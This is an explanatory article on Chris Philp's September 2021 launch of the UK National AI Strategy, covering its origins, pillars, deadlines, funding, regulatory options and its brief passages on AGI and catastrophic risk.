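# Chris Philp and the launch of the UK's National AI Strategy, September 2021

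## How did Chris Philp come to launch the strategy, and what was his part in it?

On 22 September 2021 Chris Philp, a junior minister at the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), launched the UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) with a speech at the AI Summit in London. The strategy was Britain's first national plan for artificial intelligence and covered the next ten years. In it, ministers promised a White Paper (a document setting out proposed policy) on regulating AI and, in a few short passages, undertook to take seriously the possibility of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual tasks people can do. Philp had been in the job for six days, and work on the strategy had begun at least six months before he arrived, so its contents don't necessarily reflect his own opinions.

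### Where the strategy came from

The strategy followed the AI Sector Deal, a package worth nearly £1 billion that the government agreed with the AI sector in April 2018. As part of the deal, ministers set up the Office for AI and the AI Council. The Office for AI was a small team of civil servants, shared between DCMS and the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS), in charge of AI policy across government. The AI Council, formed in 2019, was a committee of experts from industry, universities and the public sector that met quarterly to advise the Office for AI and ministers.

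The AI Council did most to get a national strategy onto the agenda. Its *AI Roadmap*, published in January 2021, made 16 recommendations under four headings: research, development and innovation; skills and diversity; data, infrastructure and public trust; and adoption across the economy. Some concerned funding and institutions, including assured long-term funding for The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, and a ten-year programme of fellowships, PhDs and master's courses. Others concerned using AI in health care, in defence and in cutting carbon emissions. The Council's members, who drew on more than 100 other experts, wanted Britain to "double down" on what it already funded and to plan for the next 10 to 50 years. They also pointed to spending by competitors. Germany had committed €3.1 billion to its own strategy up to 2025, and France €1.5 billion up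 to 2022.

The AI Council had listed what it thought worth doing, and it wanted the government to choose priorities and set a timetable. It said explicitly that it had not written a draft strategy. A House of Lords committee was asking for something similar, a five-year strategy that a Cabinet committee would commission and approve. In DCMS's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), dated 24 February, ministers replied that they were still considering the idea.

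About two weeks later, on 11 March, Oliver Dowden, then secretary of state at DCMS, announced the strategy as one of his ten priorities for technology. The UK government's *New strategy to unleash the transformational power of Artificial Intelligence* gave it three aims: economic growth through widespread use of AI, ethical and trustworthy development, and resilience through skills and research. Kwasi Kwarteng, the business secretary, backed it in the same announcement. Officials had already made some progress on it. Minutes of that day's meeting of the AI Council (2021) record that the deputy head of the Office for AI presented the strategy's scope and its "emerging vision and priorities" to members, before Dowden joined for the last item.

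The finished strategy has three main parts, or "pillars": the AI ecosystem, benefits for all sectors and regions, and governance. Of the Roadmap's topics, research, skills and access to data went mostly into the first pillar and adoption into the second. Governance, which the Council had put under the same heading as data and infrastructure, got its own pillar.

### The reshuffle and the new minister's brief

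Boris Johnson, the prime minister, reshuffled his government between 15 and 18 September. On the first day he replaced Dowden with Nadine Dorries, until then a health minister. On 16 September he moved Philp, the MP for Croydon South, to DCMS from the Home Office, where Philp had been the junior minister for immigration compliance and the courts. According to Computer Weekly's *Whittingdale and Warman ousting completes reshuffle*, every minister with responsibility for digital, data and technology policy lost that job. Amanda Solloway, the BEIS science minister who had shared responsibility for AI policy, also moved. Kwarteng stayed, and was the only minister whose name was on both the March announcement and the September document.

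Philp became Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for Tech and the Digital Economy, a post at the lowest of the three ministerial ranks. AI was one of many subjects in his brief, which DCMS had not yet confirmed in full on the day of the launch. The trade press that day covered him as the new gambling minister. Racing Post's *Chris Philp named new gambling minister following cabinet reshuffle* (2021) reported that he was taking over a review of gambling law, and SBC News' *Chris Philp appointed gambling minister as reshuffle continues* (2021) noted that he had already commented on the collapse of Football Index, a betting platform.

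The best guide to the rest of Philp's brief is a slightly later UK government page, *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for Tech and the Digital Economy*, which names the two people who held the post after him in 2022. It lists duties including the Office for AI, technology policy, the digital strategy, online harms (the government's term for what became online safety) and gambling. Philp's own duties were probably similar. He kept the post until July 2022, when he resigned over Johnson's leadership. He later became chief secretary to the Treasury, minister for the Cabinet Office, policing minister and, from November 2024, shadow home secretary.

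Philp formally replaced Matt Warman, but lists of office-holders oversimplify who had been responsible for AI before him. In the ministerial portfolios published by DCMS (2020), Warman was responsible for broadband, mobile coverage and cyber security, while Caroline Dinenage was responsible for digital and technology policy. Dinenage and Solloway signed the February 2021 reply to the Lords, in which DCMS described responsibility for AI policy as split between ministers in the two departments. They had also appeared together as witnesses on AI before a Lords committee.

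Written answers to MPs make it even less clear who held the AI brief before Philp. Warman (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered for DCMS in June on international standards for AI, and Whittingdale (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered in July on the European Union's proposed AI law. John Whittingdale was the department's minister for media and data. Departments divide such questions among their ministers, so a name on an answer is weak evidence of who held the brief. Dinenage has the better claim to have been Philp's predecessor on AI, though no minister had the subject alone.

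### Who did what on launch day

Dorries and Kwarteng signed the foreword. Dorries, as secretary of state, also laid the strategy before the House of Commons in a written statement, which a DCMS minister repeated in the Lords on 11 October (DCMS, *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, 2021). Philp gave the speech and supplied the ministerial quotation for the press release.

That short quotation appears in the UK government's *New ten-year plan to make the UK a global AI superpower*, ahead of a long run of endorsements from companies and research bodies. Philp said that AI technologies "generate billions for the economy and improve our lives", and that Britain already ranked third in the world. He described the strategy as a foundation for ten years of growth and a way to "play a leading role in shaping the way the world governs" AI. Press offices commonly draft lines like these for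 ministers, and these contain nothing that isn't in the strategy.

Six days is too short to write a strategy like this one. It runs to more than sixty pages and includes commitments for the Ministry of Defence, the Department for Education, the health service and the research funders, which must have taken months to agree across government. Philp (2021) supports this in *Minister Chris Philp's speech at the AI Summit*, where he said that the Office for AI had "led on developing the Strategy" and had spoken to hundreds of organisations and individuals since the Roadmap came out.

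Most of the officials, unlike the ministers, had stayed in their jobs. The AI Council's March minutes name eight people from the Office for AI. Seven of them, including Sana Khareghani, who ran the office, are also on the staff list in *Showcasing Artificial Intelligence in the United Kingdom*, a magazine the office published around the time of the launch.

So the substance of the strategy was not Philp's work, but the dates do not rule out late changes. The foreword under Dorries's name must have been finished after 15 September, and a new ministerial team could have asked for other edits in the same week. The dates also do not show how the earlier decisions were divided between Dowden, Kwarteng, Dinenage and the officials, or whether Philp agreed with what he was presenting. British ministers defend government policy collectively, whatever they think of it in private, so his speech is good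 evidence that he was willing to defend the strategy but rather weak evidence that he would have written the same one.

### The speech

Philp opened the speech with his own background, the only part that could not have come from any other minister at the department. He said that this was his first speech in the post and that he was one of very few MPs with a background in science, having studied physics at Oxford. At 21 he had also co-founded a distribution business, which he and his partners later floated on AIM, the London market for smaller companies. After two takeovers it became part of Tesco. The firm had used software to predict what stock to order, so that it could hold very little and still deliver the next day. He conceded that an AI audience would find this "extremely rudimentary".

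He then turned to the industry's strength, saying that some 1,400 private British technology firms had raised £13.5 billion in the first half of 2021, more than double the German figure. He named DeepMind, the London AI laboratory, along with BenevolentAI and Exscientia, which use AI to look for new drugs. He also said, as he did in the press release, that Britain was the clear leader in Europe and third in the world, "behind only the USA and China - and I know we can catch them up".

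The ranking has a basis, but a narrower one than the phrase suggests. In the strategy, the UK government ranked Britain third, behind the USA and China, for private investment in AI companies in 2020 and for the number of such companies. It also ranked Britain third for citations of AI research per head of population, but did not name the two countries ahead. These rankings don't show how far Britain was behind second place, which could be a very long way. Philp was bolder about catching up than the government's own advisers. The AI Council had written in January that Britain "cannot, and need not try to, compete equally" in every part of the economy and should pick the areas where it could lead. It had also noted that Canada and Germany were ahead on commercialisation, as measured by patents.

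To explain why AI deserved a minister's attention, Philp borrowed from Andrew Ng, an American computer scientist and entrepreneur known for comparing AI to electricity. Philp said AI would do for the coming century what electricity and then ordinary computing did for the last. He called it a "meta-enabler", something that supports activity in a huge range of fields, including some where its use is not obvious at first. The strategy is based on the same idea, which economists call a "general purpose technology", with James Watt's steam engine as the example. This is an optimistic view of AI as an input to the rest of the economy. Philp did not mention AGI in the speech.

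Philp then cited the £2.3 billion already spent over seven years and gave his thanks, starting with the AI Council. The council had helped the government see what AI could do in the early months of the pandemic, and had then set out how AI might help rebuild the economy. He also thanked colleagues across government and many of the people in the room.

After naming the three pillars he read out a list of things that the government would deliver "from day 1". It was long and mixed:

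- fellowships, doctoral centres, conversion courses and new visa routes, to increase the supply of skilled people;
- a report on how much compute (the computing power needed to train and run AI systems) the country would need;
- a joint programme of the Office for AI and UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, to develop AI outside London and the South East;
- a Defence AI Strategy and a Defence AI Centre;
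- a pilot of an AI Standards Hub, to coordinate British work on international technical standards;
- an analysis of algorithmic transparency, and new guidance on AI ethics and safety for the public sector.

"Day 1" was an optimistic description. In the timetable at the front of the strategy, the Defence AI Strategy is the only one of these plans due within three months. The compute review, the standards pilot, the transparency analysis and the visas are due within six months, and the regional programme and the ethics guidance are listed under "next 12 months and beyond". Several of the skills schemes already existed, and the promise was to continue them. Philp may have meant only that work would start at once, which is a fair reading, but a listener could easily have expected more.

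He spent longer on regulation than on any other item in the list, promising a "pro-innovation" position within a few months and a light touch until then. He closed by calling the strategy the start of a new conversation, and said he was echoing Dorries's foreword: "AI is here now. It is improving our lives now." The published foreword expresses that idea but does not contain those sentences. Its closest line is "This is the age of artificial intelligence." His speechwriter may have been working from an earlier draft of the foreword.

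### The written answers of 27 September

Five days after the launch, Philp answered two written questions that MPs had tabled on 17 September, his second day in the post. One MP had asked what assessment DCMS had made of how workers could share in productivity gains from AI. Another had asked what definition of equality the strategy would use and what consultation had taken place with equalities groups.

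He gave identical text to both. Philp (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence*, cited the newly published strategy and its ambition that everyone should benefit from AI. He said the effects of AI on equality would be "an important consideration" in later policy on regulation. He also mentioned new master's conversion courses, which retrain graduates from other subjects, with up to 1,000 scholarships intended to bring in under-represented groups.

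Philp did not answer the question about productivity. It was about an assessment, and he neither described one nor admitted that there was none. Conversion courses affect who gets to work in AI, but they have little to do with how a warehouse or an insurance office divides the gains when software makes its staff more productive. His second reply came a little closer to an answer. Philp (2021), in *Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport*, said that the government would involve regulators and equalities groups in its work on AI regulation. But the MP had asked about past consultation, and Philp gave no example of any, nor did he define equality.

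Philp gave the same answer, word for word, to a third question, about how the government would take equality into account in developing the strategy, according to Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. The answer fits this question better, since the question roughly invited a general statement of intent. Stock paragraphs are common in written answers, and officials usually draft them, so the repetition probably reflects a department clearing a backlog after a reshuffle more than any view of Philp's about workers or equality, though he did put his name to the text. The text also mistakenly refers to 2,500 new conversion courses, while the UK government's launch press release refers to up to 2,500 places on such courses.

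## What did the strategy promise under its three pillars, and over what period?

The UK government based each of the strategy's three pillars on an assumption about the coming decade. It assumed that progress in AI depends on access to people, data, compute and finance, and that countries compete hard for all of them, so Pillar 1 aims to secure these for Britain. It also assumed that AI would become mainstream in much of the economy but that some sectors and regions would miss out unless someone acted, so Pillar 2 aims to spread its use. Pillar 3 covers regulation, which the government assumed would have to keep pace with a fast-changing technology.

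The National AI Strategy used a broad working definition of AI as machines that do tasks normally requiring human intelligence, especially when they learn from data how to do them. This covers email spam filters as well as AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. The government said AI needed its own policy partly because it is harder to say who is liable for what a system does when it acts with some autonomy. It also said that some models need very expensive computing, and that products can take longer to reach the market because so much of the work starts as basic research.

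### Pillar 1: people, data, compute and finance

Pillar 1 aimed to increase the number and scale of AI discoveries made and exploited in Britain. Most of the government's evidence for this pillar was about skills. Online vacancies in AI and data science had risen by 16% in a year, 69% of vacancies were hard to fill, and 49% of firms said that a lack of AI skills among job applicants had affected their business. In a survey by the AI Council and The Alan Turing Institute, only 18% of respondents thought that the existing workforce had enough training in AI.

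Ministers mostly responded by continuing existing schemes. The visa routes were newer, though the government had already announced them in its Innovation Strategy. One would let graduates of top universities abroad come to Britain without a job offer. The conversion courses had enrolled more than 1,200 students in their first year, a small number next to the more than 110,000 vacancies in 2020. Over 40% of the students were women, a good result for diversity given that 53% of firms in a government survey had no women among their AI staff.

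The main promise for research was a National AI Research and Innovation Programme, which UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) would run across all its research councils. The government thought British AI research was strong but split between disciplines, and that too little of it reached the wider economy. The programme would fund basic research, high-risk ideas and work on making AI trustworthy, and link regional groups of researchers and businesses through the Turing Institute.

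Ministers promised to publish a policy framework in autumn 2021 on how the government could help make more data available. They cited an estimate that cleaning and preparing data takes up 80% of the time on an AI project. They were also consulting on whether to let developers use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to check AI systems for bias.

Under this pillar, the strategy acknowledged a government report suggesting that Britain's large-scale computing was behind that of the USA, China, Japan and Germany. The only response specific to AI was the compute review on Philp's list, which the Office for AI and UKRI would carry out. However, according to the law firm CMS (2021), in *"National AI Strategy"*, the USA was the only other country whose national AI strategy dealt with compute capacity.

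British firms developing or adopting AI raised £1.78 billion in 2020, compared with £525 million in France and £386 million in Germany. But firms with a working product often could not raise the larger sums they needed to grow without selling to foreign owners. The UK government promised to study this funding gap and report in autumn 2022. It would also use new powers under the National Security and Investment Act to screen foreign investment.

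### Pillar 2: adoption across sectors and regions

Pillar 2 aimed to raise productivity by spreading AI through the whole economy. The UK government conceded that Britain had been better at inventing technologies than at turning them into products. Research by the consultancy EY for DCMS found that 27% of organisations had introduced AI into their business processes, 38% were planning or piloting it, and 33% had no plans to adopt it. Large organisations were far more likely to have started. Ministers promised more research into why organisations adopt AI, and also aimed to understand when they should not.

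The main new scheme was a joint programme of the Office for AI and UKRI for sectors with high potential but little use of AI so far. It would help businesses find uses for AI, help developers start companies to serve them, and bring in investors. The UK government's press release described it as a programme for sectors "based outside of London and the South East", such as energy and farming, and Philp described it similarly. The strategy sets no such geographical limit. Most of the work in a farming programme would take place outside the capital anyway, so the two descriptions may differ little in practice. But the regional description fitted better with "levelling up", the government's promise to narrow the gap between richer and poorer parts of the country.

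The Intellectual Property Office would consult before the end of 2021 on how far copyright and patents should protect works and inventions made by AI. It would also consult on ways to make it easier for AI developers to use copyrighted material. This wording favoured developers because it presented easier access as a goal, not an open question.

Much of the rest of Pillar 2 was about the state as a user and buyer of AI. The NHS AI Lab would begin discussing a draft strategy for health and social care, due for launch in early 2022 and setting the direction up to 2030. The Defence AI Strategy and Defence AI Centre on Philp's list also came under this pillar. To show what buying AI might save, the UK government described a military trial of software that adjusts electricity use in real time. Early tests suggested a cut of at least 25%, or £50.9 million a year, but that sum assumes the same percentage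 saving at every site covered by a £203.6 million bill.

### Pillar 3: governance

Under Pillar 3, ministers aimed for the world's "most trusted and pro-innovation" system of AI governance. They listed harms that AI might cause or worsen, including bias, loss of privacy and physical or financial damage, but gave no figures for these, although they had given figures for skills and adoption. They also repeated an admission from an earlier policy paper that some digital businesses were operating "without appropriate guardrails".

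The most important promise was a White Paper in early 2022 on how to regulate AI. Most of the others concerned tools that can work with or without new law:

- The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government expert body, would publish a roadmap for AI assurance. Assurance means having someone check whether a system is safe, fair and does what its maker claims, rather as an auditor checks a company's accounts.
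- The pilot AI Standards Hub would work on international technical standards, which are generally voluntary.
- The Central Digital and Data Office would work towards a standard for algorithmic transparency across government. The UK government said that no other country had one at national level.

CMS noted that Britain and Australia were concentrating on technical standards while other jurisdictions were looking to legislate on AI. The government was also cautious about making transparency compulsory. The Commission on Race and Ethnic Disparities, which had reported to ministers earlier in the year, wanted a mandatory transparency duty on public bodies that use algorithms in significant decisions about individuals. Ministers committed to developing a standard and left the question of a legal duty to a consultation on data protection. The pillar also includes actions on AI safety and catastrophic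 risk.

### A ten-year plan with about a year of deadlines

The table of key actions at the front of the strategy is the best test of the ten-year horizon. It lists 39 actions:

| | Next 3 months | Next 6 months | Next 12 months and beyond | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pillar 1 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 17 |
| Pillar 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| Pillar 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Total | 10 | 15 | 14 | 39 |

These figures come from the printed document. In the web version, the UK government gave the middle group "6-12 months" instead of six and listed 38 actions, leaving out one on the Global Partnership on AI, an international body. It is unclear which deadline ministers intended. The White Paper, promised for early 2022, fits six months, but the study of private funding, in the same group, was due to report in autumn 2022, which fits the longer period better.

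Of the strategy's actions, 25 were due within a year and the other 14 had no end date. One of those 14 is the National AI Research and Innovation Programme, the first action listed under Pillar 1. Eight of the 25 dated actions are promises to publish something, and several more are promises to consult, evaluate or consider. CMS wrote that most of the policies were not time-bound and worried that people might read the strategy as a "to-do list". The complaint about timing fits the body of the document better than the table, where most actions have a deadline.

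The strategy's ambitions span ten years, but its dated commitments cover roughly the first year. There is a reasonable case for this, since AI was changing quickly and a detailed timetable for 2029 would have been mostly guesswork. The UK government also said it would publish "detailed and measurable plans" for the first stage later in 2021, and a set of indicators separately.

The bigger weakness is that the long-term goals have no numbers. Ministers wanted Britain to have the "highest amount of economic and productivity growth due to AI", but they didn't say whether that meant higher than in other countries or as high as possible, or how to separate growth due to AI from other growth. That would make it very difficult to judge in 2031 whether the plan had worked.

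### Past spending and new money

The £2.3 billion that Philp cited was past spending, from 2014 onwards, and works out at about £330 million a year. The UK government itemised roughly half of it:

- £372 million invested in AI companies through the British Business Bank;
- £250 million for the NHS AI Lab;
- £250 million for connected and self-driving vehicles;
- £172 million for the Hartree National Centre for Digital Innovation, which works on high-performance computing;
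- up to £100 million for doctoral training centres;
- £46 million for the Turing AI Fellowships.

These come to about £1.19 billion. The list also includes investment in the Turing Institute and in master's courses, without amounts. The government said the list was not complete.

According to the University of Birmingham's *The National AI Strategy*, the strategy "does not announce any new investments" and gives an impression of "ambitious intentions, awaiting investment". Philp did not claim that it contained new money, but after describing past spending, he said "this is just the start", which his audience could fairly have taken as a hint of more to come.

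Timing probably explains the gap. The Treasury was due to publish its spending review, covering three years of public spending, on 27 October, five weeks after the launch, and a department can rarely promise large sums just before a review. techUK's *UK National AI Strategy launched today* (2021), a summary by the technology industry's trade body, reported that the Office for AI would publish a delivery plan, including the level of investment, after the review.

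In October 2021, the month after the launch, the chancellor announced 2,000 more master's scholarships and twice as many Turing awards for leading researchers. By July 2022 the UK government had also announced £117 million for doctoral training centres. These were separate decisions and should not be counted as funding in the strategy.

### The case for and against sector-led regulation

In 2018, the UK government agreed with a House of Lords committee that "blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate", and from then on it left AI to existing regulators. The Information Commissioner's Office dealt with AI that uses personal data, the Financial Conduct Authority with AI in banking, and the medicines regulator with AI in medical devices. In the strategy, the government defended this sector-led approach and then raised serious doubts about it.

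It gave four reasons for keeping it:

1. The boundaries of AI are unclear. Many harms from AI are older problems in a new form, and what counts as the AI part of a system keeps changing.
2. Uses of AI are so varied that a general law could cover only a limited amount. Someone would still have to work out the details for each use.
3. Regulators and industries had already begun to respond, and helping them do more would be quicker than agreeing one set of rules for every sector.
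4. AI arrives together with other changes, such as mobile working and the dominance of large online platforms. Regulators can deal with the combined risk of a particular use without having to isolate the part that AI plays.

The evidence only partly supports the third reason. *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* (Roberts, Babuta and colleagues, 2023) found that the Information Commissioner's Office had been among the most active regulators, producing guidance on auditing AI. However, the equalities regulator published no guidance on AI between 2018 and 2021, although bias was one of the main harms ministers had named.

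They also describe a practical obstacle that the government left out of its list. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland control some policy areas that AI affects, including health care and education. To pass a general AI law, Westminster would have to rely on powers it has kept, such as those over data protection, win the consent of the devolved governments, or override them.

Against the sector-led approach, the UK government set four problems:

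1. Regulators might make inconsistent or even contradictory demands, which would put off companies working in several sectors.
2. Their responsibilities might overlap, leaving it unclear who was in charge and letting some issues fall through the gaps.
3. The debate might narrow to existing general laws, especially data protection, when the risks of AI are much wider.
4. International bodies were writing their own rules and standards, which could overtake any British attempt at a consistent approach.

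Fairness is one example of the overlap. Equality law, data protection law and the Financial Conduct Authority's rules on treating customers fairly each address it differently, and a bank that uses AI to decide on loans could be subject to all three.

The two lists are more compatible than they look. The reasons for a sector-led approach are mostly reasons against one detailed AI law, while the problems are mostly about coordination. A government could accept both lists and conclude that regulators should stay in charge but follow some common principles. That was one of the three main options that ministers left open for the White Paper:

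1. remove existing rules where there is evidence that they hold back innovation unnecessarily;
2. keep the sector-led approach and give regulators the freedom to work flexibly;
3. add principles or rules specific to AI that apply across sectors, to support the individual regulators.

The government could combine the first option with either of the others. It did not list a single comprehensive law like the one the European Union had proposed, or a new AI regulator, but said it might consider other options. Whichever it chose, regulators might need more staff, expertise and coordination. Ministers had asked the Turing Institute to help examine what regulators already had.

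Roberts and colleagues concluded that the strategy "did little to update" Britain's position on governing AI and left the substance to the White Paper. They were right about the policy, but the government had now said publicly that it was time to decide "whether our existing approach remains the right one", and had listed some good reasons why it might not be.

### Did Philp go further than the policy?

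Philp told the AI Summit that the government would seek to keep "regulatory intervention to a minimum" and would generally use existing structures. It would have a "permissive mindset", making innovation easy "while avoiding any public harm where there is evidence it exists". The White Paper would set out this policy, which he also wanted to reassure the public and give businesses certainty.

The government had already taken this position in July 2021. In the UK Government's plan *Digital Regulation*, Oliver Dowden wrote that he expected "a deregulatory approach overall", with protections for consumers. Under that plan, officials who thought intervention "strictly necessary" were to consider alternatives such as technical standards before regulation. The accompanying press release, *New plan to make Britain global leader in innovation-focused digital regulation*, said the government should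 "only regulate when absolutely necessary". The strategy explicitly builds on this plan, so Philp had good grounds for treating minimal regulation as the general policy.

On AI, though, Philp went further than the National AI Strategy, which sought to avoid "unnecessary burdens" but did not promise to keep intervention to a minimum. His preference for existing structures is close to the second option for the White Paper, which the government had said it would test against the alternatives. He mentioned neither the alternatives nor the four problems. On the day, techUK contrasted his line about minimal intervention with the strategy's question about whether the sector-led approach was adequate. It had no interest in exaggerating the doubts, since it considered technology-specific regulation "undesirable and impractical".

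Philp's qualification about public harm is a real but fairly weak limit on the promise. Read strictly, it would have the government wait for evidence of harm before acting, and with a new technology that evidence tends to come late. The strategy gives this reading some support, since the UK government wrote in it of addressing "actual risks and harms". But in its three options, the strategy requires evidence only for removing rules. Philp required evidence for preventing harm and didn't say what evidence the government would want before it deregulated.

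He put much less emphasis on light regulation in an interview for Raconteur's *Will the new national strategy make the UK an AI superpower*, where he said that businesses should have "clear rules, applied ethical principles and a pro-innovation regulatory environment". This is almost word for word from the strategy's ten-year vision. He may have emphasised light regulation more in the speech because his audience was AI companies and developers.

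## What did the strategy say about the long-term risk of AGI?

The UK government wrote about AGI in two short passages of the strategy, totalling about 600 words. In the introduction, under the heading "The longer term", it explained why AGI deserved attention. At the end of Pillar 3, under "AI risk, safety, and long-term development", it said it took the risk seriously and promised some work on it.

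Even so, they were a change of tone. In 2018, the House of Lords committee on AI decided that the real risks were "far more mundane" than superintelligent machines (quoted in Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman's 2025 history of British AI regulation, *From Turing to Tomorrow*). Boris Johnson raised the subject at the United Nations in 2019, when he asked whether AI would mean helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators", but *From Turing to Tomorrow* notes that no policy immediately followed.

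### The passage in the introduction

"The longer term" begins with a warning about predictions. The UK government wrote that since the 1950s periods of hype about AI had given way to "AI winters", when the promised advances stayed "about 20 years away". It accepted that AGI "may seem like a science fiction concept" but said that concern about it was not confined to the fringes of the field. Its "first focus" would be the economic and social effects of existing systems. It then took a "firm stance" on watching how the technology developed, taking seriously "the possibility of AGI and 'more general AI'", and steering the technology in a peaceful direction that suited human aims.

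Ministers did not define "more general AI". The phrase seems to cover systems that can do many different tasks, even if people do most of them better, which would make it a more useful term than "AGI". ChatGPT, which OpenAI released 14 months later, fits that description rather well.

In the strategy, the government said that full AGI would transform "almost every aspect of life", but it expected AI to have effects on the scale of the car or the internet "long before any system 'wakes up'". It concluded that it had a responsibility to look at both the extreme risks of AGI and the existing "dual-use threats" from technology with both peaceful and harmful uses. It did not say how likely AGI was or when it might arrive.

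### The sources in the footnotes

In the web version of the strategy, the UK government cited three sources for this passage: a 2016 magazine article, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019), and a paper by GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

Russell also co-wrote the article, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), with the political scientist Allan Dafoe. They were replying to Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who had argued that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity. Etzioni had asked researchers when they expected superintelligence, and 67.5%, including Russell, had answered that it was more than 25 years away. Dafoe and Russell objected that superintelligence could be dangerous even if it was far off, and that Etzioni had not asked about danger at all. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had asked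 about it in a survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad".

This is decent support for the claim that the concern was not fringe, though Bostrom's figure combines bad outcomes with catastrophic ones. The article also presents one side of a debate between experts that ministers did not mention, and two of their three sources share an author.

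Dafoe and Russell also described the danger differently from the government. They wrote that it "need not arise from spontaneous malevolent consciousness". They worried about people giving objectives to a system more intelligent than themselves, with results they could neither predict nor reverse. On this view, a system could be catastrophic without ever "waking up". The government put that phrase in quotation marks, so it may have meant it only figuratively, but it could still mislead a reader about what the risk is.

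In a footnote, the government cited GCHQ's *Pioneering a New National Security* (2021) for the promise to direct AI towards human aims. The paper is an odd choice, because although it discusses ethics at length, mostly the ethics of GCHQ's own use of AI, it is dismissive of AGI. It describes computers with general intelligence as "for now, firmly the stuff of science fiction" and says that engineers will "certainly not" build machines that can truly replace humans in the foreseeable future. This is compatible with the strategy's position, because a government can prepare for AGI without expecting it soon, but the paper shows much less interest in AGI than the strategy does.

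### The passage at the end of Pillar 3

The second passage opens with the government's clearest statement on the subject, that it takes "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. "Non-aligned" means the system's aims do not match human aims. Ministers had written about the possibility of AGI in the introduction, and here they wrote about a particular way it could go wrong.

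The strategy's next sentence listed present dangers: deepfakes, misinformation from authoritarian regimes, and attacks on consumers or critical infrastructure. The strategy then said that Britain needed protection both from "bad actors using AI" and from "risks inherent in unsafe future versions of the technology itself". The distinction matters because a measure that works against one may do nothing about the other. For example, the government planned to use its powers over foreign investment against "a small number of potentially concerning actors". This could keep a British AI company out of hostile hands, but it would not help if well-meaning developers built a system they could not control.

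The UK government made four promises that bear more directly on long-term risk. They are scattered between the table of key actions, the passage itself and the list of actions that follows it:

| Promise | In the table of key actions? | In Pillar 3? |
|---|---|---|
| Set up medium- and long-term horizon scanning to make government more aware of AI safety | Yes, within 6 months | No |
| Have the Office for AI coordinate work across government to assess long-term AI safety and risks | No | Yes, undated |
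| Monitor progress in AI in a "more precise and timely" way | No | Yes, in the passage only, undated |
| Work with national security, defence and leading researchers on catastrophic risks | Yes, "next 12 months and beyond" | Yes, undated |

Horizon scanning, which means looking systematically for early signs of change, is the only one of the four promises with a deadline. The first three overlap so much that officials may have been describing a single piece of work in three ways. The Office for AI's assessment was to include "evaluating technical expertise in government and the value of research infrastructure", so the government would first find out whether it was equipped to judge the risk.

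Ministers worded the fourth promise in two ways. The table says the aim is to understand "what public sector actions can safely advance AI and mitigate catastrophic risks", while the Pillar 3 list says it is to understand "how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks". The table version is about the state's own actions and includes advancing AI as a goal. The Pillar 3 version is only about risk, and aims to prevent catastrophes, which is more ambitious than mitigating them. The most likely reason for the difference is untidy editing, but it leaves unclear which task the government had set itself. In both versions, the government promised to understand something but did not commit to acting on what it learned. It also did not say what counted as a catastrophic risk, or whether AGI was one.

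None of the four promises came with a budget, a named official or a test of success. The lack of a budget is the least significant, since the strategy contained no new money for anything else either. The lack of a test is more serious, because a government could hold a few meetings with researchers and truthfully say it had kept the fourth promise.

### Why was AGI missing from the launch?

AGI and catastrophic risk do not appear in Philp's speech or the press release. Philp came closest when he promised to update guidance on "AI ethics and safety in the public sector", which is about how public bodies use existing systems. He used "the biggest challenges humanity faces" to mean problems that AI would help to solve.

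In his speech, Philp mentioned three of the four Pillar 3 actions due within six months. He left out horizon scanning for AI safety, although the speech was long enough to include it. The UK government left both horizon scanning and the transparency analysis out of its press release. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, spoke only of benefits in his endorsement in the release, although his company's progress had helped to start the British debate about catastrophic risk.

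There are several possible explanations:

- Philp was speaking to AI companies and developers, whom he wanted to "locate and scale up in the UK". A warning about uncontrollable AI would have suited that aim badly.
- The passages were a small part of the strategy, and only two of its 39 listed actions concern long-term risk. Someone choosing highlights could have left them out without giving it much thought.
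- Press officers may have feared headlines about killer robots. Ministers had themselves conceded that AGI sounded like science fiction.
- Philp was new to the job and may not have known much about this part of the document, or may not have thought it important.

The first two explanations need the fewest assumptions, but they are still guesses. The press release counts a little against any explanation that depends on Philp's own opinions, because officials would normally have drafted it and it leaves out AGI too. We can infer almost nothing about what he thought of the risk from his silence in one speech.

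### Who wanted the passages, and how they responded

Three months before the launch, Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther (2021) had publicly asked for something very similar. In *Future Proof*, a report for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, they urged ministers to embed extreme risks in the "upcoming AI strategy". They defined extreme risks as threats with a global reach, ranging from disasters that kill perhaps a tenth of humanity to human extinction. They rated the government's attention to such risks from AI as "amber", meaning there was some policy but not much.

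Two of their recommendations on AI closely resemble what the government later promised. Ord and colleagues wanted better foresight and tracking of progress in AI research, at £600,000 a year, and more technical AI expertise in government, at £1.5 million a year. They also wanted £35 million a year for a pool of free computing power for AI safety research and other socially useful work. Other recommendations, such as keeping AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, have no counterpart in the passage on risk.

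Some supporters of the report have credited it with the AGI passages. The timing and the overlap make that plausible but don't prove it. The same ideas were circulating among a fairly small number of experts, any of whom could have put them to officials. The government had also already stressed "low-probability, catastrophic-impact threats" of all kinds in its Integrated Review of security and foreign policy, published earlier in 2021.

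Toby Ord, the report's first lead author, was a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. After the launch he issued a joint statement with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They said the government was "taking a leadership position" by recognising its responsibility to anticipate and manage the risks, and should "be commended for doing so". They repeated the table's wording of the promise to work with researchers on catastrophic risks, said they were "delighted" by it, and offered their centres' help.

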